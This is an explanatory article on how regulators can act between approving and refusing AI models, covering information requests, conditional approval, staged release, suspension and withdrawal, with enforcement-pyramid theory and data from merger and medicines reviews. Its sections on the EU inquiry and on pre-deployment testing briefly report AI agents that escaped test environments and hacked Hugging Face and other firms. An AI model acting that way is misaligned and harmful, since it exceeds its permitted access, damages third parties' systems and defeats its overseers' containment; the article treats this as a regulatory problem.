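# Graded regulatory powers over AI deployment: conditions, staged release, requests for evidence, and withdrawal

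## What a regulator can do between approving and refusing an AI model

Graded regulatory powers are the measures a regulator can take between approving a product unconditionally and vetoing it, which means forbidding its deployment altogether. To count, a measure must bind the developer in law or in practice. Regulators of medicines, aircraft and company mergers have used these powers for decades. Governments are now starting to use them on AI models, where they range from a letter asking for test results to an order to switch a model off. Much of the interest in these powers arises because a developer may well expect a regulator to delay or restrict its model but never to forbid it, in which case the threat of a veto has little effect on how carefully the developer builds.

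A developer about to release a model that can work on a computer for days without supervision might submit a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular setting. Typically the developer writes the case before a major decision, an outside party such as an auditor reviews it, and the company's board or a regulator then uses it to decide. Safety cases are common in nuclear power and aviation. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) supports using them for frontier AI (the most capable models at any given time) because some uses are safety-critical, meaning that a failure could kill people or destroy a lot of property.

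Suppose the regulator finds the developer's case good but incomplete. The developer has shown that the model refuses to help with weapons and that its safeguards hold up against determined attackers. But the longest test of unsupervised work ran eight hours, and customers will leave the model running for a week.

### The possible answers, from mildest to most severe

The regulator can make a request for information, which is a formal demand for documents, data or answers. Here the developer would have to run the longer tests or hand over records it already holds. Where the law sets a deadline for the review, the regulator may also be able to stop the clock, which suspends the deadline until the applicant supplies what the regulator asked for. The longer the developer takes to answer, the more sales it loses. Once a model is on sale the incentive reverses, because the company keeps earning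 while it drafts its reply and the public bears the risk in the meantime. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has reached this step with two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in early December that the Commission was weighing their answers about AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that had hacked the company Hugging Face and three other firms. Formal investigations could follow before the end of the month.

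A regulator can also approve a model with conditions. The developer may launch but must, for example, finish the week-long tests within ninety days, watch for runaway sessions and report any incident. This causes the developer little delay, but it shifts risk to the public, who will be using the model before anyone knows the test results. The regulator must also find people to check that the developer meets the conditions.

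Staged availability means releasing a model first to limited users, places or uses, and reviewing it before each expansion. The developer might start with fifty vetted security companies and cap unsupervised runs at eight hours, the longest its evidence covers. Until the next review, it loses the income from all other customers, who have to wait or go to a rival.

With binding commitments, the company proposes the measures and the regulator makes them legally enforceable, usually without finding that the company has broken any law. The US counterpart is the consent order, an agreed order whose breach carries penalties. Because the developer proposed the commitments, it will find it harder to argue later that they are impossible to keep. During negotiations, a developer waiting to launch is under more pressure to agree quickly than one whose model is already on sale.

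A regulator can suspend, withdraw or recall a model only after its release. Suppose an approved model starts breaking into other companies' servers on the fourth day of a customer's run. The regulator can suspend it through interim measures, which are urgent temporary orders made before an investigation reaches a finding. The developer must then stop offering the model, or the part that caused the trouble, until the regulator knows more. Before anyone has shown who was at fault, suspension imposes losses on the developer and on every business that has built a product on the model, but waiting leaves the owners of the servers to bear the losses from the break-ins.

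Withdrawal stops further supply of a product already on the market. Recall also requires the developer to take back or disable what users already have. The difference is obvious for a car, but it nearly disappears for a model that runs only on the developer's own servers, because cutting off access does both at once. If anyone can download a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the developer can take the files down in a minute but will never get all the copies back. In either case the developer loses the revenue and its customers have to rebuild on something else, while any delay in carrying out the order leaves other people exposed to the harm.

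Refusal is the last resort. It bars the developer from deploying the model, so the developer must either write off the money it spent on training or fix the fault and apply again. The delay also deprives would-be users of any benefit from the model.

This order is a rough ranking by how much of the market a measure takes away from the developer and how hard the measure is to undo, and the details of a measure can change its place. A three-day suspension may restrict a developer less than a commitment to keep a feature switched off for two years. A request for evidence that pauses the review deadline and requires a test nobody knows how to run will keep a model off the market about as effectively as a refusal, without the regulator having to announce one.

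### Before and after deployment

Before deployment, the developer has to persuade the regulator to approve the model, and a gap in the safety case can delay its release. After deployment, the regulator usually has to justify stepping in. In EU law on general-purpose AI models, which can serve many different purposes, *Article 93* allows the European Commission to request measures to reduce a risk where its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk". Showing that a developer ran an eight-hour test when a week-long one would have been better probably wouldn't meet that standard. However, a regulator that acts after deployment has better evidence, because some faults show up only when a great many people use a model for purposes its makers never tried.

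A regulator could also step in well before launch. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets out a path on which companies first notify the government of planned frontier training runs. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment, perhaps in the form of a safety case, before training starts. In time they might need approval, as the operators of rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments do now. Training runs are long, expensive and planned well ahead, so a review beforehand can fit into work the company is already doing. The weakness of such a review is that the model does not exist yet and cannot be tested, so the safety case would have to rest on forecasts of what it will be able to do.

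The line between before and after release is also less clear for AI than for a drug or an aeroplane, because a company can use a model internally for months before any customer sees it. The agents in the EU inquiry escaped from test environments. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that some lawyers think the EU's AI Act does not cover that kind of testing, because it exempts research. If they are right, a power that begins when a model reaches the market begins too late for this sort of accident. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and many other advocacy groups asked for models to be examined before deployment "both internally and externally", and gave the recent escapes as the reason.

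### Powers in law and requests that companies obey

Some graded powers come from a statute, with penalties attached. Others are requests that companies comply with even though they could lawfully refuse. The EU has moved from voluntary requests to statutory powers. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, enforces extra duties for the most capable ones, which the AI Act calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the Office could only engage with companies informally until 2 August 2026, and that from that date it could compel them. The Act still uses the verb "request", but it backs those requests with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

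The United States has instead set up a voluntary arrangement through President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Developers can let the government examine their strongest models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", and the National Security Agency decides which models have enough hacking ability to qualify. The same section states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The law firm Ropes & Gray told its clients in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the order, though "voluntary in form", creates a substantial system for reviewing models before release.

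On 12 June the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). It did so under export controls, the rules on what companies may send abroad or share with foreigners. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to be sure of complying (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Two weeks later the government informally asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its GPT-5.6 model, with access approved customer by customer (Stan, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, 2026). OpenAI probably read the request with Anthropic's licence requirement in mind. Informal requests tend to carry weight when the government has a formal power it could use instead, even one that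 legislators wrote for another purpose.

In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the American arrangement as a de facto licensing system. Such a system lets a government act quickly, because it needs no new statute and can change its demands from one model to the next. The drawbacks fall mostly on those outside government. Officials finished the testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner still could not establish which models it covered. Without access to the framework, developers cannot design their safety cases to meet it, and outsiders cannot tell whether the government is treating two companies alike.

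A request also works only while the company has reasons to comply. In late September the heads of several leading AI companies signed an accord at the White House, promising internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The signatories have since agreed to hire those auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The deadline makes a broken promise easier to spot but doesn't create a penalty for breaking it.

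### Why a veto is hard to believe

A threat is credible when its target expects the threatener to carry it out because doing so would serve the threatener. By that measure, a threat to refuse a leading developer's model outright is weak. Much of the economy now depends on these companies. Rugaber and colleagues noted that spending on data centers had sped up American growth and lifted the stock market, so a veto that scared investors would hurt the government that issued it. Rivalry between countries also discourages refusal. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) recounts that on 21 May Trump backed out of signing an earlier draft of the June order because he worried that it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness. That draft was much like the voluntary order he signed twelve days later. The developer also knows far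 more about its model than the regulator does. ARI and its co-signers complained that lawmakers have no "meaningful insight" into what the models can do, and Christoph described the EU unit that watches the riskiest models as small and the supply of qualified outside evaluators as even thinner. A regulator that gets most of its evidence from the applicant will have trouble defending a refusal in court. None of this proves that a government would back down. The letter to Anthropic, sent ten days after the June order, took two of the strongest models in the world away from their customers, though it relied on a rule about foreigners and there was no finding that the models were unsafe to release at home.

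### Who holds which power in December 2026

No US statute yet lets the government block a model because it is unsafe. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models but cannot stop a release. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) count three serious bills in Congress that would let the government block a model. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before release, and they think this would in effect write the administration's current practice into law. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, already regulates through filings made before launch.

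| Who | Powers over AI models | Source of the power |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, through the AI Office | Can demand information, evaluate models, make commitments binding, require restriction, withdrawal or recall, and fine; gives no approval before release | Statute (the AI Act) |
| US government | Can require export licences for named models; otherwise relies on voluntary testing before release and on informal requests | Export-control law, an executive order and company agreement |
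| Cyberspace Administration of China | Requires a security assessment and a filing before launch for public services able to sway opinion; can order a service to suspend | Administrative regulation |

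## Why a smaller penalty can be a more credible threat, and when it is not

A developer may doubt that a regulator will ban its model and still take a milder threat seriously, because a milder penalty is usually easier for the regulator to impose. But a mild penalty changes the developer's behaviour only if the penalty is worse for the developer than complying.

### A small model of threats

Suppose a regulator tells a developer to fix a fault in its model or face a penalty, and the developer refuses. By imposing the penalty the regulator gains a benefit, B, which is mostly the harm it prevents. It may also gain some reputation, R, because other developers will find its next threat easier to believe. Against this it has to set the cost of acting, K, which covers staff time, litigation, political trouble and whatever good the model was doing for its users. The regulator carries out the threat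 only if

B + R ≥ K.

The developer compares what it expects to lose by refusing with what it would pay to comply. If the penalty would cost it L, the chance of suffering the penalty is p, and the fix costs C, it complies only if

p × L > C.

Here p is how much refusing raises the chance of the penalty. The penalty gives a developer no reason to fix anything if the developer expects it either way.

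The figures in this example are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| | Ban | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the regulator (B) | 200 | 120 |
| Cost to the regulator (K) | 500 | 50 |
| Reputation needed before it will act (R) | at least 300 | none |
| Loss to the developer (L) | 900 | 150 |

Banning the model would leave the regulator 300 worse off, so the regulator will do so only if it values the gain in reputation at 300 or more. The developer will not believe the threat of a ban unless it sees some sign that the regulator values reputation that much. Restricting the model would leave the regulator 70 better off even with no gain in reputation, so the developer believes the threat of a restriction.

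If the fix costs 100 and the developer sees a one-in-ten chance of a ban, its expected loss from the ban is 90, so it will not pay for the fix. The restriction would cost it far less than a ban but is nearly certain, so the developer will pay for the fix to avoid it. If the fix costs 400, the developer will accept the restriction and leave the fault alone. Only the ban is large enough to make it pay for the fix, and only if it puts the chance of a ban above 44%.

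Restricting a model first can make the threat of a ban more credible. If the developer does nothing in response, the regulator has a record to show a court and is harder to accuse of overreacting. Suppose this reduces what the regulator loses by imposing a ban from 500 to 350. It then needs a gain in reputation of only 150 to justify the ban. A developer that holds out now loses 150 for certain and risks losing another 900, so it will spend 400 on the fix once it puts the chance of a ban above about 28%. Without the threat of a ban, even a restriction that was certain to be imposed could not persuade the developer to spend more than 150. Graded powers therefore let a regulator enforce a wider range of duties, but enforcing the expensive ones still depends on a severe penalty that the developer thinks might be imposed.

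Reputation is the hardest of these quantities to judge. It is probably worth most early on, when companies are still learning how the regulator behaves. Christoph compares the AI Office's position with the European Commission's first months of enforcing the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months, and then against TikTok, Meta and others. None of the early cases produced a fine in the first year, yet Christoph thinks they persuaded platforms to stop treating the law as a formality. This is one observer's interpretation and isn't based on measurements, but it fits the model, because opening a case takes little effort and changes what companies expect. If a court throws out the regulator's first big order, however, the reputation term R is negative, and every later threat becomes harder to believe.

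### The enforcement pyramid

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) gives the standard account of graded penalties, which describes a regulator's powers as a pyramid. Officials do most of their work at the wide base, where they try to persuade the company to comply. If that fails, they send a warning letter, then impose a civil fine, then prosecute, then suspend the company's licence, and finally revoke it. Each layer is narrower than the one below because the regulator should need it less often. The steps differ between industries, and Ayres and Braithwaite care more that there are many of them and that the top one is severe.

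Part of their reasoning comes from game theory. In 1984, John Scholz modelled regulation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating a cooperative opponent but both do badly if both cheat. When the game is repeated, tit-for-tat is often a good strategy. A regulator following it would leave a company alone at first, punish it promptly if it cheated, and leave it alone again as soon as it complied.

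Braithwaite reached much the same policy by watching inspectors in coal mines, drug companies and nursing homes. Nursing homes often made costly changes even where the authorities never prosecuted anyone, and managers said they did so because it was the law or because it was best for the residents. The model above cannot explain this, since these homes' expected loss from breaking the rules was about zero. Ayres and Braithwaite conclude that companies have mixed motives. Threatening a manager who already means to comply is insulting, and may make someone who cared about the residents want to outwit the inspector instead, which they see as another reason to begin with persuasion.

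Ayres and Braithwaite make an argument about drastic penalties that is close to the one in the model. Many agencies have only one power that matters, the power to suspend or revoke a licence. Taking a television station off the air is so extreme that an agency can do it only for extraordinary offences, and the station's owners know this. Ayres and Braithwaite compare such an agency to a country with nuclear weapons but no army, which may be easier to push around than one that can answer a small attack with a small force. Similarly, they say, where the sentence for rape is death, jurors who find that excessive will not convict.

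Gaps between penalties cause a related problem. If a law covers five offences of rising seriousness but has only two penalties, suited to the third and fourth, either penalty will seem cruel for the two mildest offences and feeble for the worst. A company that commits the worst offence may even profit from it. More penalty levels also make stalling less profitable. Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin showed in 1985 that a company can gain by refusing at first even when compliance is cheap, because bargaining delays the expense and may win concessions. That advantage can disappear if penalties and inspections increase while the company bargains.

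The theory also holds that persuasion works because the regulator can fall back on a severe sanction. Ayres and Braithwaite expect that with a taller pyramid, more of a regulator's work will be done by persuasion at the base, so an agency able to inflict great harm will rarely have to. They call such agencies "benign big guns". Their evidence is a classification of 96 Australian regulators by how they enforced the rules. One cluster of agencies had enormous powers, such as taking over banks or stopping production on oil rigs, and never or hardly ever used them.

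This pattern has two possible explanations. Companies may have believed in the powers so firmly that the agencies did not need to use them, or the powers may have been too drastic to use and everyone knew it. Ayres and Braithwaite give closing a television station as an example of an unusable penalty, yet they count the Australian Broadcasting Tribunal, which could do that, among the benign big guns. They acknowledge that the data could not show which of the 96 agencies achieved their goals. In *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, Braithwaite also presented the idea as tentative and asked how far an agency could get by bluffing.

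Some agencies have got quite far by bluffing. British water pollution inspectors in the 1980s could expect only tiny fines from the courts, so they talked up the humiliation of a court appearance and acted as if punishment were inevitable. Ayres and Braithwaite doubted that such a bluff would last long in a country as litigious as the United States. It would probably last no longer against an AI developer with a large legal department.

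A harsher top step does not always help, either. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* cites research by Erica Chenoweth and colleagues, who found that nonviolent resistance movements succeed about twice as often as armed ones. Adding a violent wing makes a nonviolent campaign less effective, which counts against the big-gun idea as a general theory of influence. Revoking a licence is very different from armed struggle, so the finding applies only loosely to regulators, but it does show that a background threat can undermine persuasion.

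Ayres and Braithwaite also apply the pyramid to whole industries. A government can let an industry regulate itself, then require each company to write rules that the state approves and enforces, and then impose its own rules, at first choosing whether to punish violations and finally punishing them automatically. The industry has a reason to make each arrangement work because the next one is stricter. On this view, the accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 sits near the base, and its value depends partly on whether the companies expect Congress to pass a stricter law if they break it.

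### Where escalation breaks down

The pyramid works only if the regulator can safely start gently. Baldwin and Black (2007), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, object that with a potentially catastrophic risk the regulator may have to go straight to the upper levels. The objection is strong for some AI models. If a developer is about to publish the weights of a model that could help someone make a weapon, a warning letter uses up the only time the regulator has to act. The usual reply is that the regulator can choose where on the pyramid to start. Braithwaite later proposed matching the response to the company, with negotiation for the well-meaning, deterrence for the calculating, and removal from the market for the incompetent or irrational. This answers the objection only if the regulator knows in advance what sort of company and risk it is dealing with.

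Regulators may also never move from milder measures to more severe ones. Baldwin and Black give many reasons, including too few staff, fear of the political consequences, unsympathetic courts, and poor information about how the company has responded so far. They drew on their study of enforcement by Britain's environment department, for which they carried out fifty interviews across seven areas of its work. One finding about fisheries is a particular problem for the theory, which assumes that a warning takes little effort. A National Audit Office report found that fisheries officials dealt with some offences by written warning, but only if the same evidence would have stood up in court. If officials have to build a full case before sending a warning, they lose much of the saving, and K for the mild measure rises towards K for the severe one. An AI regulator that had to prove a model dangerous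 before it could limit access would have the same problem.

A regulator willing to escalate may still have little influence, because competitors often put more pressure on a company than its regulator does. Where several agencies share a job, the company may also not know whose demands matter. The British study found three bodies dealing with the illegal dumping of rubbish alone. Returning to milder measures after escalating is also difficult, because a company that has just been prosecuted may be less willing to cooperate.

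Karen Yeung, whose work Baldwin and Black discuss, also objects that the pyramid is unfair because it ties punishment to how cooperative the company is. A company that has done widespread harm but apologises may be punished lightly, while a stubborn one is punished heavily for something trivial. Regulators can limit this by publishing guidelines on when they will escalate, which also makes their threats more predictable. Too many guidelines, though, would remove the flexibility that made the pyramid attractive.

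### When a penalty becomes a price

A company that can afford the penalty may pay it and carry on. In the invented example, this happens when the fix costs 400 and the restriction costs 150. Parker (2006), in *The "Compliance" Trap*, found real cases of this in a study of how the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) dealt with cartels, which are secret agreements between competitors to fix prices or share out customers. The study draws on 83 interviews with officials, lawyers and businesspeople, and examines four cases that people on all sides regarded as among the ACCC's most successful. In one, suppliers of electrical transformers made estimated profits of more than twice the penalties they paid. In another, fire protection companies made more than fifty times their penalties, even before allowing for the chance that nobody would have caught them.

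Robert Wilson, who ran one of the transformer companies, told the researchers he had known the arrangement was illegal. Fines at the time were around A$100,000, which he called "unquestionably palatable". He also said he had acted to keep his factory open and save jobs after laying off many of his workers. A company in that position has a very high C, so deterring it would take a far larger penalty than a regulator would guess from the profits alone.

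Raising fines only partly solves this. Some of the fire protection companies were too small to have paid the maximum fine, and a fine that bankrupts a company also hurts its workers and creditors. Small fines with no heavier penalty to back them up may be the worst choice. Ayres and Braithwaite criticise the US workplace safety agency for constant "flea-bite fines", which annoyed employers enough to ruin cooperation without frightening them into compliance.

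The usual way to keep developers from treating a penalty as a price is to raise it with each refusal. A developer can budget for one fine, but it is much harder to budget for a series that ends with the loss of its market. Restrictions can also reduce the danger when a developer leaves the fault in place, whereas a fine leaves the public as exposed as before. For example, a developer may accept a limit of eight-hour sessions indefinitely, but its customers will not be running the model unsupervised for days.

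### The compliance trap

The ACCC made its small penalties hurt by publicising its cases, pursuing individual managers as well as companies, and often settling only if the company admitted liability. Companies and their lawyers told Parker that the publicity and the long investigations worried them more than the fines. TNT, a freight company, settled in one afternoon for A$6 million after an opening demand of A$23 million. It then said publicly that it accepted no guilt and had settled for purely commercial reasons.

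This success caused a new problem, which Parker calls the compliance trap. Many executives did not think running a cartel was seriously wrong, so they saw the ACCC's tactics as unfair, and large companies complained to ministers. The government did not reappoint the deputy head. It gave the ACCC's chairman, Allan Fels, a final term of three years and eight months instead of the usual five, then chose a successor more acceptable to business. A regulator without political support may therefore achieve little if it goes easy on companies, or lose its leaders if it is tough.

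In terms of the model, each successful use of a middling penalty can give the industry a reason to raise K for the next one, and frontier AI developers have the political influence to do this. The evidence is limited, though, because the link between lobbying and the lost appointments is partly inference, and the same government later announced that it would make cartels a crime, which would have been unthinkable twenty or thirty years earlier. Parker still recommends giving the regulator a full range of penalties, up to criminal ones, and advises regulators to refuse settlements in which the company denies wrongdoing. Severe penalties matter partly because they show companies that the law treats the offence as serious. But the regulator also needs support from politicians, and its own skill cannot replace that support.

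### Middle options that displace refusal

The middle options may weaken the regulator as well as add to its powers, because they give officials a comfortable alternative to a refusal they would otherwise have made.

With a much more dangerous model, again using invented figures, a ban might bring the regulator a benefit of 600 at a cost of 500, for a net gain of 100, while a restriction might bring a benefit of 200 at a cost of 50, for a net gain of 150. A regulator with both powers will restrict the model, whereas one that could only ban it would do so and prevent three times as much harm. Choosing the restriction is sensible if the cost of 500 is mostly the loss to people who would have used the model well. If it is mostly hostile ministers and years in court, officials have spared themselves trouble at the public's expense. In the first example, by contrast, a regulator that could only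 ban the model would have left it alone, so the restriction was a clear improvement.

Australia's financial regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), is the best-documented case of the worry. Kenneth Hayne, a former High Court judge, led a public inquiry into misconduct by banks and financial advisers, which issued its final report in February 2019. Legg describes Hayne's concern as ASIC's "predisposition towards negotiated outcomes rather than litigation". In a passage quoted by Money Management, Hayne wrote that when misconduct came to light, little usually happened beyond an apology, a slow programme of repayments and long negotiations. The negotiations might end in a small fixed fine, "immaterial for the large banks", or in an enforceable undertaking, a binding promise in which the bank conceded only that ASIC had reasonable "concerns".

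Between January 2008 and May 2018 ASIC started 1,102 proceedings, according to figures from Hayne's interim report published in ifa, a trade publication for financial advisers. Of these, 238 were criminal and 277 were civil, and ASIC handled the other 587 itself, for instance by banning individuals or suspending licences. It also accepted 194 enforceable undertakings. ASIC was capable of going to court, but only ten of the proceedings were against major banks. We cannot tell from the figures how many cases it should have brought against the banks, or whether, without undertakings, it would have brought more cases or taken no action.

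Hayne's report recommended that ASIC begin each case by asking whether a court should decide the consequences, and that it rarely use fixed fines against large corporations, but it did not propose abolishing the middle options. ASIC had already adopted the slogan "why not litigate?", and an editorial in Money Management argued that this approach risked undermining one of its core legal objectives. Still, changing the first question is a remedy that is easy to adopt. An AI regulator could require its officials to write down why they had not refused a model before they considered what conditions to attach.

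A legislature can go further and require the regulator to act. Baldwin and Black mention an American law that specifies what the bank regulator must do when a bank's capital falls to particular levels, so the threat doesn't depend on officials' willingness to carry it out. This works for banks because capital is a number that both sides can calculate. Tests of AI models also produce numbers, but people agree much less about which score means that a model is too dangerous to sell.

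Officials may resist any such rule. *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?* (2013) suggests that practitioners liked the pyramid partly because it supported the professional independence they wanted, even though gradual escalation proved hard to carry out. A regulator with the discretion to fit its response to the company can also stay on the lower steps indefinitely. It is most tempted to do so when a condition has already failed, as when a drug on sale fails its follow-up trial or a company breaks a consent order.

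### What tests of the theory have found

Few researchers have tested the theory as a whole. Van Duin, Dekker and colleagues (2018) tested one part of it, whether companies report information to a regulator more accurately after hearing that the regulator intends to be supportive. They found no effect on average. The result depended on the company's time horizon but not on the company's size.

A larger body of evidence comes from a survey of Australian companies about their dealings with the ACCC. Researchers sent questionnaires to 2,321 of the country's largest businesses in 2004 and 2005, shortly after Fels retired, and 999 replied. *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement* (Nielsen and Parker, 2009) used the companies' accounts of how each side had reacted to the other during investigations. It found little sign that the ACCC played tit-for-tat, even though the regulator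 was officially committed to the pyramid. Where the ACCC did, there was a little evidence that companies behaved better, and none that their attitudes improved. A more conciliatory style, in which the regulator tries to get offenders to face the harm and repair it, was associated with better attitudes but not with better behaviour.

Parker and Nielsen (2011), in *The Fels Effect*, sorted 898 of the companies by their opinions of the ACCC. The largest group, 415 companies, thought the ACCC was likely to punish them severely but was unfair and inflexible. Another 312 did not find it threatening. Only 171, or 19%, saw it as both strong and fair, which is how the theory says a regulator should appear. Fear of the ACCC had some influence on whether a company took practical steps to comply, such as managing its legal risks. Companies that saw it as strong and fair did better on those steps and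 had better attitudes to the law.

These results favour a regulator that can threaten companies and still be reasonable, but the causation could be reversed, because a company that already complies may find it easier to think well of the ACCC. One person answered for each company, and nobody checked the answers against the company's conduct. Parker and Nielsen also concluded that a company's resources and management style probably explain more about its compliance than its opinion of the regulator does.

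## Requests for more evidence and stopped review clocks

A request for more evidence can work as a penalty while a product is waiting for approval, though regulators don't usually intend it as one. An official can write a request in an afternoon, so the regulator's cost in the model, K, is close to zero. If the review clock also stops, the applicant loses money each day it waits. It has no reason to doubt that the regulator will carry out the threat, because the delay has already begun.

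Suppose the developer whose longest unsupervised test ran eight hours applies under a law that gives the regulator 90 days to decide and forbids any release before then. On day 60, officials notice the gap in the evidence, ask for a week-long test and stop the clock. The developer can run the test and send in the results, which restarts the clock with 30 days left. The developer can also delay its answer, perhaps until it has a better model to submit, or withdraw the application. If its answer raises a new doubt, the regulator can ask again and stop the clock again.

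Some invented figures show how this can end. Approval today would be worth 600 to the developer, but that value falls by 4 a day as rivals release better models. Each round of tests takes 60 days and costs 40, and the developer thinks there is an 80% chance that any given round will be the last. It carries on as long as

q × (V − d × t) > a,

where q is the chance of approval after this round, V is what approval is worth now, d is the daily loss, t is the length of the round in days and a is the cost of the tests. In the first round the left side is 0.8 × 360, or 288, so the developer runs the tests. In the second it is 96, which is still more than 40. By the end of a third round approval would be worth nothing, so the developer withdraws. It has spent 80 on tests and lost 480 in value, and nobody has refused it anything. A developer that expected three rounds from the start would not have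 applied.

A refusal usually requires someone senior to take responsibility for it. In EU merger cases, civil servants investigate but the College of Commissioners, the Commission's political leadership, adopts the final decision, according to The Global Legal Post's *European Union*. A European medicines refusal must state its grounds, and the company can demand a re-examination. Staff can send a question without senior approval, stated grounds or the risk of re-examination, and few people will criticise an official for wanting more evidence about a dangerous product. An understaffed office of cautious officials can also block a product this way without intending to.

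### How the clock works for mergers and medicines

The European Commission reviews large mergers in two phases, and the companies may not complete the deal until the Commission clears it. The first phase lasts 25 working days, or 35 if the companies offer commitments, according to Dechert's *DAMITT Q2 2026* (2026), a law firm's tracker of merger reviews. If serious doubts remain, an in-depth phase adds 90 working days, and limited extensions are possible. If a company misses the deadline for answering a question, the Commission can demand the information by formal decision and stop the review clock until it receives a complete answer.

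Dechert's *DAMITT 2025 Review* (2026) found that the Commission stopped the clock in both of the in-depth reviews that ended in 2025. In one of them the companies also agreed to extensions, which Dechert calls "voluntary" in quotation marks. Companies can refuse an extension, but their case is then decided by officials who have just said they need more time. The formal reviews averaged 7.1 months, compared with about five and a half months for the standard 25 plus 90 working days.

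Much of the waiting happens before the clock starts, while companies discuss a draft filing with officials and no deadline applies. In 2025, companies whose mergers were cleared in the first phase with remedies had spent an average of ten months on these talks before a formal review limited to 35 working days.

For medicines, the European Medicines Agency has 210 days to assess an application. It stops the clock when it has questions, normally at about day 120 and again at day 180, and restarts it when the company replies. The European Commission then has 67 days to make the legal decision. The whole process averaged 421 days in 2025, according to the agency's *Key figures in 2025*. Even if both bodies used all their allotted time, 144 days remain, and companies presumably spent most of them preparing answers. The agency recommended 104 medicines for approval that year, so a stopped clock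 is usually a normal part of getting a drug approved.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments, checks foreign investments for national security risks, though only the President can block a deal outright. The committee has 45 days to review a deal and another 45 to investigate it, plus 15 in extraordinary circumstances. If that isn't long enough, the companies can withdraw their notice with the committee's permission and file it again, which starts a new clock.

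### Withdrawals and refusals

| Review | Withdrawn by the applicant | Formally refused |
|---|---|---|
| EU mergers, in-depth phase, 2020–2024 | 12 | 3 |
| EU mergers, both phases, 2025 | 5 | 0 |
| EU medicines, 2025 | 20 | 7 |
| US foreign investment, 2025 | 61, of which 51 refiled | 2 |

The merger figures for 2020–2024 come from the European Commission's merger statistics. For 2025, the Commission's *Report on Competition Policy 2025* (2026) lists no prohibitions and no withdrawals in the in-depth phase, and the law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2026) counted five withdrawals in the first phase. The medicines figures come from the European Medicines Agency's annual report, though the agency's *Human medicines in 2025* (2026) gives 22 withdrawals instead of 20. The seven refusals are negative opinions, one of which the agency reversed in January 2026 after a re-examination. The American figures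 come from CFIUS's *Annual Report to Congress*.

Withdrawals outnumber refusals in every row, but the comparison can be misleading. In the American row, most of the 61 withdrawals came after CFIUS had told the companies that their deal posed a security risk, and the companies wanted more time to consider CFIUS's terms. Companies filed again in 51 cases and abandoned the other ten deals. Three of those ten failed for commercial reasons. In the other seven, either CFIUS could find no safeguards that would remove the risk or the companies rejected the ones it proposed. Among deals that ended over security, the ratio of withdrawals to formal refusals is therefore much closer to seven to two than to 61 to two. Refiling is becoming more common, with companies withdrawing and refiling 18% of notices in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 25% in 2025 (Clifford Chance, 2026).

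The medicines agency reports that most of its 20 withdrawals happened because the data were insufficient to support approval. In those cases the agency's questions probably worked as intended, and it would have refused the drug if the company had not withdrawn. Withdrawing lets the company avoid a negative opinion and reapply with data from a better trial.

The merger statistics do not record why companies withdrew, but they show that withdrawal is a common way for a difficult case to end. The Commission opened only 31 in-depth investigations in the five years in which those 12 withdrawals occurred. Some of the companies will have expected a prohibition, while others may have lost their financing or changed their minds about the price.

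We cannot tell from these counts whether a question caused a withdrawal, or whether the regulator would have approved the product without asking it. The counts also leave out companies that never applied because they expected a long wait. All three systems sometimes refuse approval. The Commission has prohibited 33 mergers since 1990, so a company has good reason to take officials seriously when they say its deal is in trouble. The figures are therefore little evidence of how well questions would work for an AI regulator that had never refused a model and was not expected to.

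### Bard and Meta AI in Europe

Most AI regulators have no review clock to stop. In the US, safety review before release is voluntary, and the European Commission sent its 2026 requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after the incidents in question. China's rounds of testing before launch are closer to how medicines are reviewed. However, a data protection regulator has delayed two large AI projects in Europe by asking questions, even though it has neither a review clock nor the power to approve products.

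Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) supervises Google and Meta under EU privacy law because both have their European headquarters there. Google told the DPC in May 2023 that it meant to launch its chatbot Bard in the EU in June. Silicon Republic reported that by the week of the planned launch, the DPC had not received a detailed briefing or seen a data protection impact assessment, a document in which a company sets out the risks of using people's data and how it will reduce them. The DPC urgently requested the documents, asked further questions, and announced that Bard would not launch that week.

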